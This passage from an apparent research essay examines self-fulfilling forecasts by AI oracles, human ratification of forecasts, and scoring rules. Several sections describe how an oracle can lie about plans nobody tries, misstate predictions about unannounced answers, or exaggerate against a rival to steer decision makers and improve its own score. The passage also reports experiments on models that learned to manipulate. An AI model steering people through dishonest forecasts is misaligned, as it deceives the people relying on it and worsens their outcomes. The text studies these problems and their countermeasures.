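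In Heitzig's proposal, a neural network predicts one probability for each set that the oracle might announce, and a separate search uses these predictions to find the smallest self-consistent set. After people read this set, the event happens or doesn't, and an ordinary scoring rule grades the network's prediction for that set, so the set itself is never scored. The network's training must not take into account which set the search selected, or the network could learn to influence the selection.

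This fits the Scientist AI's division between a predictor and a scaffold. Heitzig offers the smallest-set rule as one of the explicit criteria the scaffold could use. The rule has no adjustable settings once designers decide what kinds of sets to allow. But Bengio and colleagues' scaffold releases a single answer, so it would still have to pick a number from the set or change what it publishes. Heitzig also suggests using sets in the filter that blocks harmful answers. For example, if the range of estimated risk lay partly above the safety limit, the filter could refer the decision to a person.

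### Predicting reactions to answers nobody has given

Heitzig's search requires knowing how people would react to many answers that the oracle will never announce. In whole percentages, there are 101 single forecasts, 5,151 intervals, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets. Under the conditions of the interval theorem, the search needs only the reactions to the 101 single forecasts, but someone would have to check that real people satisfy those conditions. Each event also reveals only how people react to the answer they actually read.

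Even a large number of past records may not contain the necessary information. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that if a fixed formula turns facts about a case into a forecast, the effect of the forecast can't in general be separated from the effect of those facts using the records. Suppose the oracle in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example always publishes a company's baseline profit. Actual profit is then always 1.3 times the baseline, because it equals 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the forecast. But the records would fit just as well if publishing any forecast, whatever the figure, raised profit to 30% above the baseline. For a company with a baseline of 6, the self-consistent forecast is 10.5 under the true explanation and 7.8 under the other.

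Adding random noise to the forecasts can settle the question. If the oracle sometimes publishes 5 and sometimes 7 for this company, the profit will be 7.2 or 8.4, whereas under the wrong explanation it would be 7.8 both times. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also identify cases where noise isn't necessary. For example, if forecasts come in a few categories, researchers can compare cases just above and just below a cutoff. But they advise caution about drawing conclusions about forecasts far from any that people have seen, and recommend changing forecasts gradually. If the oracle published figures between 0.35 and 0.45 for the start-up, researchers would learn nothing about the tipping point at 0.8.

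Random forecasts can also require a great many trials. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving people one of two predictions at random and testing whether the outcomes differ. If the event happens with probability *a* in one group and *b* in the other, the number of cases needed in each group is about

*N* = 3.84 × (2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²) / (2(*a* − *b*)²).

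For start-ups, this formula gives a little over 200 cases per group to distinguish a 31% chance of success from a 40% chance. Distinguishing 40% from 41%, the difference that Heitzig's wide answer makes, would take about 18,500 per group, and even then the test would detect it only about half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl point out that such trials may be too expensive or ethically doubtful in fields such as health care, where a false forecast could deprive a patient of treatment. The test also shows only whether two predictions have different effects, while Heitzig's method needs the whole reaction function.

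A small pilot study may not predict what happens when everyone reads the forecasts. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a navigation company that tests its forecasts on drivers in San Francisco before releasing them across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the drivers in the test make the forecasts come true and the wider population does the opposite. The paper proves limits on the resulting error, but these limits loosen as forecasts change more people's behavior. One example uses German records on job seekers, where predictions of long-term unemployment can determine who gets training. The limits loosen as more people are assigned to training because of a prediction. This is a problem for using forecasts to coordinate people, because such forecasts are useful only if they change what many people do.

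The low-bandwidth oracle is easier to test because it can give so few answers. Operators could try both "0" and "100" in several similar towns and see what happens. Heitzig's smallest interval needs more data, but mostly about forecasts between the baseline and the nearby equilibrium, which the oracle could explore in small steps. For the start-up, however, those steps would lower the forecast from 0.40 toward 0.1, harming the founders in the trials.

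The oracle can also regain influence through mistaken predictions about unannounced answers. If nobody tests a prediction about an answer that people never read, the network isn't penalized for getting it wrong. But these predictions help determine which set the search selects, so a network that had somehow acquired a goal could misstate them to change the published answer. A forecaster can steer a decision in much the same way by giving a false conditional forecast.

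The even-handed answer is the most vulnerable to both accidental and deliberate errors, because it depends on finding every self-consistent forecast. If the network wrongly predicted that announcing 0.9 would scare away the start-up's investors, the search could miss that equilibrium, and the founder might never learn that it was possible.

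## Can people choose which self-fulfilling forecast is published?

If an oracle gives the founder's start-up a 10% to 90% chance of success, she and her investors still have to guess where in that range the chance will fall. Instead, the oracle could work out what would follow from each possible announcement, and they could choose among the self-consistent candidates, 10%, 80% and 90%, before publishing one. A human-ratified forecast is a self-consistent forecast that people publish only after choosing or approving it by stated criteria.

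### Separating prediction from selection

The Scientist AI design divides the work in much this way. The predictor estimates the probability of an event *y* in context *x* for each answer *q* that the system might release, and the scaffold looks for a self-consistent one:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(answer = *q*)).

For example, a price forecast meets this consistency constraint if the predictor expects traders who read it to move the price to the forecast level.

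When several answers meet the constraint, Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Acceptable criteria include results on fixed tests, how closely an answer meets the constraint, and its predicted risk of leading to a harm that people have specified in advance.

Heitzig describes this step as a matter of human judgment, but the selection only has to be audited, meaning that people write down the criteria and can check that the system followed them. People could vote on the candidates, an official could sign off on one, or a formula could choose automatically.

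Once the scaffold has picked an answer, a filter compares the odds of harm if the system releases it with the odds if the system stays silent. Suppose that in the bank-run example, the chance of a run without a forecast is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Releasing a forecast of 0.9 would raise the odds to 9 to 1, 36 times as high, so any reasonable limit would block it. Releasing 0.1 would lower them to 1 to 9. If the scaffold ignored harm when choosing and picked 0.9, the system would stay silent and the risk would remain at 20%, although releasing 0.1 would have halved it. It is therefore better to consider harm when choosing an answer as well as in the filter.

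If no answer meets the constraint, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the intensive care unit, that answer is 70%, which leads the hospital to withhold the extra care. The filter might not block it. If the hospital also withholds the care when it has no forecast, the patient's risk of death is 90% either way, so releasing the answer adds no harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes giving no answer is the cautious option, and that cases where giving no answer is dangerous need separate analysis.

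The safest candidate is not always the best one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a storm will wreck the town's project even if everyone joins, and people have defined harm as residents losing money. Announcing 0 carries no such risk, so a rule that minimizes predicted harm selects it, and the residents miss an average total gain of 185. If people had instead defined harm as the town going without the project, the same rule would have selected 100. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to people, and add that a definition good enough to withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own.

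### Choosing an action instead of a forecast

People could also ask the oracle what would follow from each action and then choose the action themselves. Climate scientists already make such conditional forecasts when they project global temperatures under different levels of emissions. In the intensive care unit, the oracle would report a 90% risk of death without extra care and 20% with it. Both figures can be right, and the hospital can see which option is better.

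Boeken and colleagues work out when this makes the predicted quantity independent of the forecast. Let *F* be the forecast, *A* the action and *Y* the outcome. The condition is

*P*(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = *P*(*Y* | *A*),

which means that once we know the action, the forecast makes no further difference. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing else influences both. In the hospital, it would fail if a grim forecast also discouraged the nurses, because the forecast would then reach the patient by a second route. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things affect which, and not how strongly, this kind of separation is also necessary to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists.

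The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants but doesn't say what she would order. A prediction that she won't enjoy her meal might lead her to order something cheap, so the forecast still affects the outcome after she has picked the restaurant. Similarly, a town council might ask whether the project will work if it hires an organizer. A confident yes would encourage residents to join, even if the council had already made its decision.

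### Lying about the option nobody tries

Conditional forecasts give an oracle a new way to steer people. Hudson's example of two actions, one with a 50% chance of a good result and one with 25%, comes from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose a council must choose between plans A and B, which have these chances of success, and always picks the plan with the better forecast. If the oracle is honest, the council picks A and the oracle's expected Brier score is 0.75. If the oracle claims that A has only a 20% chance, the council picks B and the oracle's expected score rises to 0.8125. Nobody discovers the lie because the council never tries plan A, and the oracle's record looks excellent because its forecast for B was correct.

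The oracle gains because plan B's result is more predictable. If one plan had a 60% chance of success and the other 5%, the oracle would score 0.76 by reporting honestly and about 0.95 by steering the council to the plan with a 5% chance.

In the intensive care unit, an oracle that honestly reported both risks would lead the hospital to provide the care and would score 0.84. If it instead claimed that the care would raise the risk of death above 90%, the hospital would withhold it, 90% of such patients would die, and the oracle would score 0.91.

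Othman and Sandholm studied a single forecaster advising a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision maker takes the action they would most prefer. A rule that treated some outcomes as better than others could work, but someone would have to specify which ones.

In this example the oracle at least told the truth about the plan that the council chose. Boeken and colleagues show that an oracle can also gain by misreporting the chosen plan's chances. Suppose plan B is cheaper, so the council picks it if the forecast for B is at least 35% and picks A otherwise. If the oracle forecasts honestly, the council picks A and the oracle scores 0.75. If the oracle says 35% for B, the council picks B, which still has only a 25% chance of success. The oracle loses 0.01 for its inaccuracy but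 scores 0.8025, because B is more predictable. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the decision maker might respond to forecasts in any way at all, no ordinary scoring rule that meets a mild condition can guarantee correct conditional forecasts, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action.

The first of two proposed solutions is to reward the oracle according to how well things turn out. If a successful plan earns 1 point, the oracle gets 0.5 on average when the council picks A and 0.25 when it picks B, so it no longer gains by steering the council to B. But it could still claim that A has a 90% chance of success without losing anything. Adding a small accuracy score prevents this. With a Brier score weighted at 0.2, an honest forecast earns 0.65 in total, the exaggerated one about 0.62, and the lie that leads to B about 0.41. The weight has to be smaller than the difference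 in value between any two plans, or the oracle might again prefer a worse but more predictable plan.

The drawback is that the oracle then has a stake in the outcome, which the no-influence designs try to avoid. Hudson adds that people often find it hard to specify how much they value each outcome, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what they want.

The second solution is to penalize only inaccuracy, and not the unpredictability of the event. Suppose the council gives the same forecast *p* to *n* similar cases, and a share *s* of them succeed. The penalty

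(*s* − *p*)² − *s*(1 − *s*) / (*n* − 1)

is on average equal to (*p* − *q*)², so an oracle can't improve its score by making events more certain. If it lied about plan A to get plan B chosen, it would gain nothing, though it would lose nothing either. This method needs at least two comparable cases for each action it scores, so it can't help with a decision that people make only once.

A third approach, which Hudson credits to Yiling Chen and colleagues, is for the decision maker to try every action with some probability and give more weight to the oracle's scores on rarely chosen actions. If the council picked a plan once in 100 times, it would multiply the oracle's score for that plan by 100. Any lie could then lower the oracle's expected score. But few councils would agree to occasionally carry out a disastrous plan to keep an oracle honest.

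### Two oracles in competition

Hudson's own remedy is to score two or more oracles against each other and have the council believe the most favorable forecast for each plan. With two oracles, the Brier score and an honest first oracle, the following happens:

| The second oracle's forecasts | Plan chosen | First oracle's average score | Second oracle's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 25% (honest) | A | 0 | 0 |
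| A 20%, B 25% | A | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| A 50%, B 60% | B | +0.12 | −0.12 |

An oracle can no longer keep the council from choosing A by understating A's chance, and if it exaggerates B's chance, the council will test the exaggeration. If both oracles gave A a 20% chance, the council would pick B and each oracle would score zero. But either one could then gain 0.09 by reporting A's true chance.

The proof of Hudson's main theorem extends this reasoning. The scores always add up to zero, and in equilibrium each oracle averages zero. If the council picked a plan because some oracle claimed it was better than the best plan really is, another oracle could describe that plan honestly without changing the council's choice, and would earn more than zero. If some oracle understated how good the best plan is, another could report it honestly, get it chosen, and again earn more than zero. Neither situation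 can be an equilibrium, so the council takes the best plan and every oracle is honest about it.

Hudson proves that only these zero-sum rules can give this guarantee among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike. So an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident, and developers would have to build it in.

People may find it hard to follow the rule of always believing the more favorable forecast, since it means ignoring some of the oracles. A council could average the forecasts instead, but then the guarantee holds only with two oracles, unless the oracles can form coalitions. With three or more, one honest oracle may be unable to outweigh the others.

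The oracles also have only a weak incentive to be honest about plans that the council rejects. The council could strengthen this incentive by always picking a plan on which the oracles disagree. But if the forecasts contained even slight random errors, the oracles would disagree about every plan, and the council would in effect choose at random. Hudson shows that it is safer to choose at random among only the plans that the council would be willing to carry out.

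Having many options is less of a problem. The council can divide 1,024 detailed plans into two halves, ask for forecasts of what will happen if it continues with each half, and discard the half with the worse forecast. After ten such comparisons, one plan remains. The council can even use just one comparison if it first asks an oracle which plan it will end up choosing, then compares that plan with all the rest.

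Hudson tested the idea on a toy problem with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favored the actions with the best forecasts. The training deliberately gave the models credit for influencing the decision. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the action the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy rose on both measures and the decision maker's results kept improving.

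A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson made two different forecasts from the same model by randomly switching off parts of it, and had them compete. This removed the manipulation faster and more completely than just no longer giving the model credit for influence. The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, or trained with more than two competing forecasts.

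The theorem assumes that every oracle knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, an oracle can gain by exaggerating to steer the council toward the plan its rival understands least. Suppose both oracles know that plan A has a 50% chance of success. Plan B has a 45% chance, but only the first oracle knows this. The second thinks it is 10%. If both report what they believe, the council picks A and each scores zero. If the first oracle instead says 51% for B, the council picks B, and the first oracle scores about 0.12 because the second's forecast is much less accurate. The chance of success falls by only 5 percentage points here, but the loss could be larger in other cases. Hudson lists oracles with different information as a main topic for future work, along with tests on real data.

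### A vote in the town

Nobody in the town can decide how many residents will join the project, so a conditional forecast about one person's action doesn't solve the town's problem. The residents can decide what their newspaper prints, so the predictor estimates the turnout for each figure from 0 to 100 that the paper might announce. The scaffold then discards the figures that would prove wrong and any unstable figure near 60, which leaves 0 and 100.

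The residents then see that they would gain 200 in total from printing 100 and nothing from printing 0. They vote for 100, the newspaper publishes it with a note explaining how the town chose it, and all 100 residents join.

This list of candidates is itself a conditional forecast, where the action is publishing a particular forecast. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could therefore lie about it just as Othman and Sandholm describe. Suppose again that the oracle is asked whether the project will work, and that a storm has a 5% chance of wrecking it. If the residents publish a forecast of certain failure, the oracle gets a perfect score of 1. If they publish 95%, it scores about 0.95. The oracle could get the higher score by claiming that the project would have only a 10% chance even if everyone joined. Joining would then look like a loss, so the residents would choose the forecast of failure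 and never find out that the oracle had lied.

A competing oracle could expose this by honestly reporting 95%. It would persuade the residents to publish that figure and would score about 0.72 points more than the lying oracle. The Scientist AI relies instead on consequence-invariant training, which gives the predictor no credit for the effects of its answers.

### Can a forecast come true if everyone knows that people chose it?

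Residents can reasonably act on a turnout forecast that their neighbors picked because they liked it, since turnout depends on what residents expect. A forecast of sunshine chosen by vote would tell them nothing about the weather, which doesn't depend on their expectations. If someone reads "100 will join" and believes that enough other people will act on the forecast, joining is her best reply, whether or not the oracle discovered the figure independently. The mediator's advice in a correlated equilibrium works for the same reason, and people can follow it even if they know that the mediator tossed a coin.

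Her confidence doesn't have to be high, since joining is worthwhile if the project has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding. If each of the other 99 residents independently follows the forecast with the same probability, about 57% is enough. If she put that probability at 53%, she would give the project about an 11% chance and stay home.

The vote also gives her some evidence, since it shows that many of her neighbors want the project to succeed. The town still needs the oracle to rule out wishful thinking. If residents who stayed home also got the payoff, people might vote for "100 will join" and then leave the work to others. The predictor would estimate a low turnout, so 100 would not appear on the list.

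For this to work, the predictor has to estimate how people will react to a forecast they know someone has chosen, which may differ from how they react to an ordinary one. Suppose 20 residents distrust the procedure and always stay home. Publishing a forecast of 100 would then bring in only 80 people, so that forecast would no longer be self-consistent. A forecast of 80 would be, and publishing it would still gain the residents 160.

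### When people want different things

The town's vote is easy because everyone prefers the same forecast. Suppose instead that 20 residents live beside the site, and the noise from a successful project would reduce each one's payoff by 12. The other 80 outvote them and publish 100. Once the neighbors expect the project to go ahead, they do best by joining, because staying home wouldn't stop the noise. The forecast comes true, but the town as a whole is 40 worse off than if it had published 0. Auditing would not have prevented this, because the procedure was open and followed its stated criterion.

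The technical proposals offer little help here. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to people without saying how those people should settle disagreements. The town could define harm to include any large loss to a minority, which would rule out 100, but the majority might not agree to it. Requiring unanimous consent would also protect the neighbors, but it would let any one resident block a project that was good for everyone else.

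Hudson's theorem assumes a single decision maker with consistent preferences, and a group may not have them. Suppose the town could start the project in May, June or July, and a forecast for any of these months would come true. A third of the residents prefer the months in that order, a third prefer June, then July, then May, and a third prefer July, then May, then June. Most residents then prefer May to June, most prefer June to July, and most prefer July to May. If the town votes between two months and then between the winner and the remaining month, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. July wins if the first vote is between May and June, while May wins if it is between June and July.

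Heitzig objects more generally that picking any one of several self-consistent forecasts means making a decision about someone's life for reasons the question didn't supply. Designers can avoid making that decision each time by using a fixed rule that reports a set of forecasts, but they still have to choose the rule. Bengio and colleagues could reply that ratification at least makes the decision visible. The founder can ask who chose 0.9 for her start-up and why, and she can object before anyone publishes it.

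### Control over the list

The person who draws up the list may have more power than the people who vote on it. If the list contained only "nothing" and "0", the residents would choose 0, since it saves 30 people from wasting their money, and they might never learn that 100 was possible.

A bad search can have the same effect without anyone intending it. For the start-up, a search that begins at the baseline of 0.4 and repeatedly corrects the forecast ends at 0.1 and never finds 0.9. A better method is to estimate the chance of success if each forecast from 0 to 1 were published, in steps of 0.01. That chance is higher than the forecast below 0.1, lower between 0.1 and 0.8, higher again between 0.8 and 0.9, and lower above that. Each switch between higher and lower marks a self-consistent forecast, so the scan finds all three. The scan could miss two self-consistent forecasts that were very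 close together, but an auditor with access to the predictor could repeat it in finer steps.

Bengio and colleagues' requirement also applies here, because it covers every selection made outside the predictor, including any choice among coherent candidates. A scaffold that quietly shortened the list of candidates would therefore violate the requirement. But an audit of the scaffold can't reveal that a candidate is missing because the predictor misjudged people's reactions.

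### When the predictor is wrong

Ratification depends on estimates of how people would react to announcements not yet made, and these estimates could be wrong. Suppose the predictor expects 100 people in the town to join but only 55 do. The project fails and the residents lose 55, more than the 30 they would have lost without a forecast. If the only possibilities are that 100 people join or 55 do, publishing 100 is still better on average than publishing 0 as long as the predictor has more than about a 22% chance of being right. The residents might reasonably accept that risk, but to accept it knowingly, they need the list to show how uncertain the estimates are.

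Bengio and colleagues recommend wider safety margins and staying silent more often when the predictor is uncertain. Experience would help only partly, because residents who always chose the forecast of 100 would never learn how they would react to a forecast of 0.

Forecasts that look acceptable when approved one at a time could also make a serious harm much more likely when combined. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total allowance for risk among the forecasts. For example, if ten forecasts together are allowed to at most double the odds of a harm, each could raise the odds by up to about 7%. This calculation works only if the effects combine in a known way, which developers would have to establish for each system.

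### Would people stop trusting forecasts?

Readers who learn that some forecasts are chosen for their effects might reasonably worry that others are too. A weather service or a medical model could lose credibility because a town once voted on which turnout figure to publish. Publishing only self-consistent forecasts partly addresses this worry, because the predictor must still expect the chosen forecast to come true. A forecast of 100 joiners that brought in 55 would break this rule, even if its publishers meant well.

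The newspaper could label the forecast by printing the no-forecast baseline of 30 beside the chosen figure of 100, listing the rejected candidates, and reporting the vote. Readers would then know that the figure of 100, unlike the baseline, was partly a decision. Disclosing this might weaken the forecast's effect, but the predictor can account for that when it draws up the list of candidates.

If trust fell far enough, the good forecast would no longer be self-fulfilling. Suppose that after a few failures, only 55 residents still acted on what the newspaper printed and the rest stayed home. No forecast could then bring in the 60 people the project needs, so the residents would have no good forecast to vote for. An oracle can help people choose a better outcome only while enough of them expect the others to follow its forecasts.
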